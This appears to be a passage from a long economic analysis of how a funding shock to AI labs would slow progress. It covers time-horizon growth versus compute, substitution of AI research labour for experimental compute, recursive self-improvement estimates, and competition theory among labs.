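growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Since the time horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon.

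Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. If computing power grows 3.5-fold a year, g is ln 3.5, or 1.25, and the logarithm of the time horizon grows by 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × 1.25 = 1.11 a year. The time horizon then triples every year, or doubles every seven and a half months, which is close to what METR measured. If g halves, the doubling time rises to 15 months.

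### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the theory is right, models built with the same methods but different amounts of computing power should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly estimated each model's time horizon from its scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

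They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark, and allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The R² was 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest model had too little data to make full use of its computing power. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949.

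Some flattening remained, and a curve fitted even better (R² = 0.972). If the curve is right, each additional unit of computing power yields less progress than the last, so slower growth in computing power delays progress more. Using the curve in the forecast lengthened the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this test decisive, and it covers only half of the theory. It supports a roughly constant γ over about four orders of magnitude of computing power. But it can't show whether researchers with fewer chips for experiments would find better methods more slowly, because all the models in a family use the same methods. The claim that a funding shock would slow algorithmic progress by the same proportion depends on the Jones equation.

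The basic theory also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues consider a variant in which algorithmic progress depends on both staff and experimental compute, with staff mattering more. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. A lab short of money would probably stop hiring too, so the original 50% may be the better estimate for a funding shock. Automated research could reduce the slowdown much more, because a lab could add research labour without hiring.

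### A slowdown already in OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their theory to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which computing power grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. The time horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay in reaching one month is seven years.

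Harder milestones are delayed longer because they come later, so more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. A model that is close to a milestone in 2028 has already made most of the progress toward it at the faster rate. The 80% horizon always reaches a given task length later than the 50% horizon, so it is delayed more.

OpenAI made these plans when it expected its revenue to keep growing. A funding shock would add to this slowdown or make it start sooner.

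### From 27 hours to 167

The dates in this forecast already look too late. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its older set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

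A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The time horizon has to double about 2.6 times to get there from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 9.5 months from the November report, so models would reach 167 hours in early September 2027. If the growth in computing power halved and progress slowed in proportion, each doubling would take 7.2 months, and models would reach 167 hours after 19 months, in June 2028.

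In the example at the start, the lab that halved its purchases and kept them at 100 had 300 units after two years instead of 900. That is exactly half the planned growth on a logarithmic scale. A two-year shock of this size could plausibly cause the slowdown in this calculation.

A model with a 167-hour time horizon would not necessarily be able to do an employee's job for a month. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data on AI's performance on real work inside two labs. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and most real work has neither. The comparison casts doubt on the length of the time horizon as a guide to real work, but it has less bearing on whether slower growth in computing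 power would delay progress.

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the September date by a little over four months.

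### Progress sped up much more than compute did

The recent acceleration is a better test of the theory than Llama and Qwen are. The time horizon's doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6, so its growth rose from about 3.3-fold to 10-fold a year, nearly double the exponential rate. If progress is proportional to compute growth, the exponential growth rate of compute must have nearly doubled too, from around 3.5-fold a year to about 11-fold.

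Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year. It expected a similar rate for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's research compute probably grew somewhat more slowly than its total compute, because research used a smaller share of the total in 2025 than in 2024.

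Growth in spending on computing follows a similar pattern. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You.

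Anthropic's quarterly computing costs tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, partly because of its expensive short-term rentals. But AI progress began accelerating much earlier, so this increase can't explain the acceleration. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI dates the change in that trend to October 2024, and finds that its own index of AI capabilities sped up even more, by 90%, in April 2024.

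METR looked at the same question inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR's researchers were confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The evidence is also hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

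Training compute is only one of the two kinds of compute in the theory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance, but Tadepalli calculates that this share falls below 50% once growth in research compute is included. If that is right, Anthropic's progress still depends heavily on its ability to pay for more computing power.

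### What could explain the difference

Since 2024, labs have put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts problems and learns from the graded results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rely heavily on this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon, after these models arrived. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability and have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

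Progress didn't speed up on one of the four measures, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs hadn't focused on training models under those conditions with reinforcement learning. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect better training for the kinds of tasks METR uses.

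In the theory, this would appear as a rise in γ, since the same effective compute would produce a longer time horizon. If γ had instead stayed at 0.454 while computing power grew fourfold a year, training methods would have had to become about 40 times as efficient every year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a 3.5-fold yearly gain for the earlier period, with a range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) does consider a large increase in algorithmic progress plausible at Anthropic. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress without faster growth in training compute would require methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. It is also possible that γ and the rate of algorithmic progress both rose.

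A gain from reinforcement learning could also run out. A lab can expand this training quickly while the training uses a small share of its computing power, but once that share is large, the lab needs more chips to expand it further. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far. The prediction could still come true in 2027, and a shock that cut computing power then would come when labs most needed more of it.

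### Three estimates of the delay

These explanations lead to very different estimates of what a funding shock would do. The table shows how many months models would take to go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours.

| Assumption about the faster progress | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved |
|---|---:|---:|
| All progress is still proportional to compute growth | 9.5 | 19 |
| The additional speed doesn't depend on compute growth | 9.5 | 13 |
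| The additional speed ends now | 18 | 37 |

In the second row, 1.7 of the 3.3 doublings a year come from the older trend, which depends on compute growth, and the remaining 1.6 come from other sources. Halving compute growth removes about 0.9 doublings a year, so progress slows by 26%. In the third row, the doubling time returns to seven months, and halving compute growth lengthens it to 14 months.

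A shock in 2027 would probably cause a delay of roughly 3 to 10 months, between the estimates in the first two rows. The first row is hard to reconcile with progress that doubled in speed while compute growth barely changed. The second row errs in the opposite direction, because reinforcement learning and experiments both use a lot of computing power. The third row would fit a shock that came after reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains.

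### When the slowdown would begin

All three estimates assume that halving compute growth slows progress immediately. Whitfill and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and acknowledge that a lab needs time to train a model after it gets the computing power. Algorithmic progress also takes time to adjust to a new rate of compute growth. In their equations, half of that adjustment takes a matter of months, and longer when compute grows more slowly.

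A shock in January 2027 would reduce most labs' computing power mainly from 2028 onwards. On the current trend, models would reach 167 hours before then, so the shock might barely delay that milestone, except at a lab that had to give up rented capacity within months.

Slower growth in computing power could delay later AI milestones considerably. At the current pace, models would need another 13 months to go from 167-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, or about a working year, and would get there in October 2028. If compute growth had halved before that step began and progress slowed in proportion, the step would take 26 months.

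## Whether better methods and automated research could replace lost spending

A lab that can't afford more chips can still look for better ways to use the ones it has, and it can have AI models do much of that research. If this worked well enough, a funding shock would barely slow AI progress.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Together these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year.

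That calculation assumes that methods improve independently of spending. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, methods improve in proportion to the growth of computing power. A flat budget would still buy 1.5 times as much computing power each year, but methods would improve only 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow 2.1-fold. After three years, effective compute would be about 90 times its starting level in the optimistic case and 9 times under their theory.

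### How well labour can replace computing power

AI research takes labour, from people or AI models, to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to test those ideas. When chips are scarce, researchers can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs early. But they eventually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips became 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a lab trying to keep its costs down would increase its number of researchers per chip by a percentage equal to the elasticity. Substitution is easy if the elasticity is well above 1 and hard if it is well below 1.

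Economists often write research output, R, as a function of experimental compute, E, and labour, L:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so it is 2 when ρ is ½ and 0.5 when ρ is −1. The table shows research output when compute stays at 1 and AI models multiply the lab's labour.

| Labour | Output with easy substitution (2) | Output with poor substitution (0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
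| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |

With poor substitution, output stays below 2 however many AI researchers the lab runs, because they spend their time waiting for experiments. If a funding shock also halved the lab's experimental compute, ten times as much labour would still raise output to 3.7 with easy substitution. With poor substitution, output would be 0.95, slightly below its starting level of 1.

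### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Nobody has a reliable estimate of this elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from how labs responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power. Both also helped write a later review of the evidence, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls those findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the best models do.

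Suppose, for example, that computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. The elasticity of substitution between the two appears to be 2. But if a useful experiment now also takes 100 times as much computing power, each researcher runs the same number of experiments as before, even though an experiment has become ten times more expensive relative to researchers. The elasticity is then zero. The same data can therefore be consistent with easy substitution or none, depending on how much more computing power a useful experiment now takes.

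Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

The elasticity matters much less for small cuts. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, a 1% cut in one input lowers research output by roughly 1% times that input's share of spending. Computing made up about two thirds of Anthropic's research budget in the first half of 2026, so a 10% cut in research compute would lower its research output by 6% or 7%.

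### Methods that work best at large scale

Some better methods help mainly when a lab has a lot of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how common this has been. An earlier study had estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that produced that gain.

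The researchers began with small Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power the model needed to reach a fixed score at predicting text. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over the older LSTM design was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate effects.

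Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much computing power as an LSTM to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the computing power that the trend among notable models implies for 2023. The total gain from all methods at that scale was about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and dividing computing power better between making models larger and training them on more text accounted for another factor of 3.7. These two changes, which both help more at larger scale, made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At a very small scale, the total gain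 was only about 20-fold.

The exact numbers are sensitive to assumptions. The 2023 level of computing power is tens of thousands of times that used in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two growth curves by 25% gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, and a harsher version of the same test gives a much wider range. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The analysis stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

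The 88% figure also doesn't mean that a lab with a fixed stock of chips would lose 88% of its algorithmic progress. Transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 levels of computing power, so a lab whose budget was frozen that year would still have gained a lot by switching to them. It would have missed the further gains from using Transformers at larger scales.

A lab with a frozen budget may also overlook the next method of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works best at large scale can look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the method it would replace. Less spending can therefore make such methods harder to discover as well as less useful.

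### A model in which progress stops

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods, and T is training compute. The formula uses whichever of A and T is smaller, so better methods help only until A reaches T.

If a lab has 100 units of training compute and methods of quality 50, its capability is 50 × 100 = 5,000. Improving the methods to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. If the lab then doubles its compute to 200, capability rises to 200 × 200 = 40,000, because the lab can now use methods of quality up to 200.

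In this model, a funding shock eventually stops capability progress, but research continues. When the money returned, progress would be unusually fast for a while, so part of the time gained from the shock would be lost.

Progress would stop completely only under three strict conditions. First, training compute would have to stop growing, which probably wouldn't happen under a flat budget while chips kept getting cheaper. Second, methods would already have to be good enough to make full use of the available compute. Third, researchers would have to keep producing methods designed for large training runs even when they couldn't afford such runs.

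That last condition is the most doubtful. Researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they expected their budgets to grow. If labs faced a long shortage of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers already do. They would have much less reason to look for them if the shortage lasted only a year or two, especially if they expected funding to recover.

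### Whether AI can speed up its own development

Better AI models help researchers find better methods, which produce better models. This loop is often called recursive self-improvement. If it were strong enough, progress would accelerate without more chips or human researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much gains in AI capability would have to raise research productivity to keep methods improving at the same pace. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making methods 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. But further improvements get harder to find, and past data suggest that research effort must grow about 2.7-fold to keep up the pace. Each one-point gain on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

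Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at around 9% per point on the index. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. A 9% gain per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was probably too high, but also that the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become strong enough soon.

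Even a loop below the 15% threshold would help a lab whose computing power had stopped growing. The table shows how long such a lab would take to triple the efficiency of its methods, and then triple it again. It assumes that efficiency is growing threefold a year at the start, that doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery, and that the lab hires nobody.

| Gain in research productivity per index point | First tripling | Second tripling |
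|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 9% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 15% | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |

At 9%, AI assistance would make up for much of the lost growth in the first couple of years and less and less after that. But the table assumes that each point keeps adding 9%. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the 9% would fall as the lab got more AI labour.

Some evidence suggests that extra AI labour quickly becomes less useful. METR researchers had AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, for an estimated $2,500 per 1% of additional speed.

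By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress there from accelerating further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that this threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with the speedup plausibly due to automated research and not just more computing power. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

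But Anthropic's computing power was growing very quickly during METR's review, so the review can't show whether a shortage of chips would hold the lab back.

### What OpenAI and Google have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for customers (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

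OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but their computing power rose substantially at the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts predicted.

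Google reached a more sceptical conclusion about its own research. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

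In an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI agents already control some of the computing power Google uses to develop new versions of Gemini, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace. AI could be supplying much of that effort at Google while progress stays on trend. Or the agents may have become much more useful in the weeks between the two statements. Either way, Google's report is weak evidence that automated research could already replace a large loss of computing power.

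### AI researchers need chips too

The computing power for automated research is itself expensive. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

List prices overstate what a lab spends in cash on its own AI use. The median OpenAI researcher's AI use would cost about $90,000 a year at Anthropic's ratio of about 15 cents of serving costs per dollar of revenue. But when customers are waiting for capacity, a lab that gives chips to its own agents also gives up the revenue those chips could have earned.

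If a lab lost customers, it could run research agents on the idle chips for a while. But if it lost only investment, it would have to take chips for the agents from customers, training runs or experiments.

Running AI agents on chips taken from experiments can cancel much of the agents' benefit. Suppose the lab in the earlier example gets ten times as much labour by moving 30% of its experimental compute to AI agents. If labour substitutes easily for experimental compute, research output is 4.0, instead of the 4.3 it would be if the agents needed no chips. If labour substitutes poorly, output is 1.3 instead of 1.8, so the lab loses more than half of the gain.

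Labs have been moving computing power towards agents very quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It can't sustain that rate, because if the share had reached even 2%, another 100-fold increase would take more research compute than OpenAI has.

Labs can get more AI labour from the same chips by reducing the computing power their models need to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and methods together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. So a lab with a flat budget could keep adding agents of today's quality. It would still need chips to test the agents' ideas, and more capable agents may each need more computing power.

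### Why the date of the shock matters

Labs will probably have more AI labour if a shock comes later, but whether that protects them depends on the elasticity. This table uses the same formula as before to show how much research output falls when a lab loses half its experimental compute.

| Labour before the cut | Loss with easy substitution (2) | Loss with poor substitution (0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
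| 1 | 27% | 33% |
| 10 | 14% | 48% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% |

If a lab that relied mostly on human researchers lost half its computing power, its output would fall by about a third, however easily labour can substitute for computing power. For a lab with abundant AI labour, the effect depends on how easy that substitution is. Output would barely fall if it is easy, but would halve if it is poor, because the number of experiments the lab can run would then be the only limit on its research.

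If a shock came in early 2027, labs would have automated some of their research but would still need people for much of it. They could use the chips from data centres still opening that year to develop better automated researchers before most of the chip shortage arrived in 2028. This would soften the slowdown but, on current evidence, probably wouldn't prevent it. AI assistance still appears to help too little to sustain progress without more chips, and many of the most valuable methods have worked best at large scale.

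By 2028 or 2029, a funding shock could have a much wider range of effects. If each generation of models had raised research productivity enough to pass the 15% threshold, progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and the shock would do little to slow it. If experiments had become the bottleneck instead, the shock would slow progress more than it would in 2027.

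## Whether a few dominant firms set the pace of progress

A funding shock that hit all the big American labs together would probably slow AI progress for everyone. The common argument for this is that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the best available models improve only when those companies release better ones. The argument is mostly wrong about a shock to just one lab, which would slow the whole field only if other labs couldn't take its place.

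### Who can pay to be first

Computing power is concentrated in a few firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the better-known Chinese labs, combined.

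The companies that own the most chips don't always have the best models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could each pay for another frontier lab if they saw a good reason to. Matching a model also costs much less than being the first to build it. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its reasoning model R1 a few months after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

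American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. But no American company has stayed far ahead of the others. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as taking turns in the lead.

When the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, only five points separated models from four companies in scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 53.

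### What happens when one lab slows down

Suppose three labs start the year with equally good models. Over the year, Lab A would advance by 10 units, Lab B by 9 and Lab C by 8. The frontier is the best model any of them has, so it would advance by 10.

If a funding shock halves Lab A's progress from 10 units to 5, Lab B takes the lead with 9, and the frontier moves 10% more slowly. If the shock halves the progress of all three labs, Lab A still leads but with only 5, so the frontier moves 50% more slowly.

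The result changes if Lab A starts 4 units ahead. After the shock, it would finish the year at 9, level with Lab B. The frontier would move from 4 to 9, half its usual advance, so the shock to Lab A alone would slow progress that year as much as a shock to all three labs. In the second year Lab B would overtake Lab A, and the frontier would move by 9 again. A shock to the leader therefore slows progress most when the leader is far ahead, and the effect fades once another lab catches up.

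### How trouble at one lab affects the others

The example assumes that the labs are independent, but real labs share suppliers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies for their computing power, according to Epoch AI. Some of these companies have also invested in the labs, including Microsoft, which has invested in both.

The cloud companies also sell the labs' models to their own customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales as its own, then pays for the computing and gives the cloud company an additional share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from similar sales and didn't pay for the computing. The cloud company, not the lab, may control the chips that serve these customers, so if the customers left, the lab might not be able to use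 the chips for research.

If Anthropic got into serious trouble, its suppliers could lose rent, a share of its sales and part of the value of their investments. Rivals could rent the spare capacity at first, but every lab could later run short of computing power if the suppliers built fewer data centres.

Investors' reaction would depend on why the lab was in trouble. If its latest model was disappointing, they would probably move their money to a competitor. Customers did something similar in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's fortunes diverged. If businesses had instead decided that AI wasn't worth paying for, investors would worry about all the labs.

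Staff can also move between labs. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs, according to Epoch AI. Labs with that much money could quickly hire a struggling rival's researchers, who would know which experiments had worked and which had failed. But few labs would be hiring if funding fell across the whole industry.

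The table adds some of these links to the three-lab example, with all the labs starting level. The sizes of the effects are invented.

| What happens | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Change in frontier progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No shock | 10 | 9 | 8 | none |
| Lab A's progress halves | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10% slower |
| Lab A's progress halves, and its customers and staff make Lab B 20% faster | 5 | 10.8 | 8 | 8% faster |
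| Lab A's progress halves, and trouble at a shared supplier slows the others by 20% | 5 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 28% slower |
| Lab A's progress halves, and a third of the others' progress came from copying it | 5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 25% slower |
| All three labs' progress halves | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 50% slower |

The loss of one lab could speed up progress if a rival made better use of the lost lab's staff and customers. But if labs are strongly linked, a shock to one could do half as much damage as a shock to all of them.

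### Whether competition encourages innovation

A shock that removes a lab also leaves the remaining labs with less competition. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether that makes companies innovate more or less.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a company in a very competitive market has a much stronger reason to invest in research than a monopolist does. Suppose an invention would let a company earn $15 billion a year as a monopolist. A monopolist already earning $10 billion a year would gain only $5 billion from it, because the other $10 billion would only replace profits it already has. A company in a very competitive market earns almost nothing, so it would gain nearly the whole $15 billion.

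A monopolist may still try harder than a newcomer to develop an invention if the newcomer could get there first, as Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982. Suppose the monopolist would earn $15 billion if it got the invention first and $4 billion if the newcomer did, while the newcomer would earn $7 billion with the invention. The monopolist then has $11 billion at stake, compared with $7 billion for the newcomer.

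Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition could discourage innovation. If rivals copy an invention immediately and push its price down to cost, the inventor makes no profit from it. Schumpeter also thought that companies in competitive markets had less money to spend on research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) note in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that this second point assumes financial markets work badly, because otherwise a company with a good idea could borrow or sell shares to fund it.

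That assumption is much more realistic during a funding shock. Griffith and Van Reenen also cite Kang's study of American companies prosecuted for price fixing. The companies innovated more while their cartels operated than after the cartels ended, which Kang attributes to the extra money they had for research.

### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to reconcile the two views. They studied 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often, and measured competition by profits:

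competition = 1 − (operating profit − cost of capital) ÷ sales

They averaged this across the companies in each industry. A value of 1 means companies earn no profit beyond the cost of their capital, and lower values mean less competition. As competition increased, innovation rose and then fell. It peaked at a value near 0.95, or a profit margin of about 5%, which was also close to the median in the data.

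Successful innovation can reduce competition, so a simple correlation between the two could be misleading. Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition caused by government policy, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

Their explanation depends on how close the companies are in technology. Suppose two companies with equally good technology each earn $4 billion, and either could earn $10 billion by moving one step ahead. The reward for innovating is $6 billion. More competition might reduce each company's earnings to $1 billion when they are level, and a leader's earnings to $9 billion. The reward would then rise to $8 billion, because innovating would let a company escape a much worse position.

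However, a company that has fallen a step behind and earns nothing has less reason to try to catch up when competition increases, because it would gain only $1 billion by doing so instead of $4 billion.

When competition is weak, companies that fall behind soon catch up. Most industries therefore have evenly matched companies, and more competition encourages them to innovate. When competition is already intense, one company soon gets ahead and those behind it have little reason to catch up, so more competition discourages innovation overall.

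Later studies have found the inverted U in some countries but not in others. *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, while researchers using Spanish data found a positive one. *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025) reanalysed the original British data with different statistical methods and still found an inverted U, but only under the assumption that every industry follows the same curve. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the average effect of competition on innovation is more often positive than negative.

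It's hard to say where AI labs belong on the curve. Anthropic made an operating loss of about 4% of revenue in the first half of 2026, which puts it at 1.04, beyond the model's limit for perfect competition. But the loss came from heavy research spending. Serving customers cost only 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so a measure based on that cost alone would give 0.15, suggesting very weak competition. The British data covered hardly any companies like this.

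### If a weak lab fails or a rival buys it

By Arrow's reasoning, losing a rival gives the surviving labs less incentive to replace the models they already sell, because those models now earn them more. An acquisition can be worse for progress than a closure, because the buyer may shelve the other company's work. Griffith and Van Reenen describe "killer acquisitions", in which drug companies bought smaller firms and stopped developing drugs that threatened their own products. An AI lab would have less reason to do this, because it could use the other lab's methods in its next model.

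Schumpeter's reasoning leads to the opposite prediction. The surviving firms would gain customers, could charge higher prices and would have more money for research when investors were reluctant to fund it.

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the effect of a lab's failure depends on how close it was to the leaders. If a lab far behind them closes, the leaders still face equally strong rivals and have just as much reason to hurry. If a close rival fails and leaves one lab well ahead, that lab has less reason to hurry. In the simplest version of the model, a company one step ahead stops innovating until someone catches up.

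An earlier version of *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002) predicted that companies may innovate more when they are under pressure from debt, especially if they face little competition. This could apply to a lab that has to release a better model to pay its suppliers, as long as it can still afford the research.

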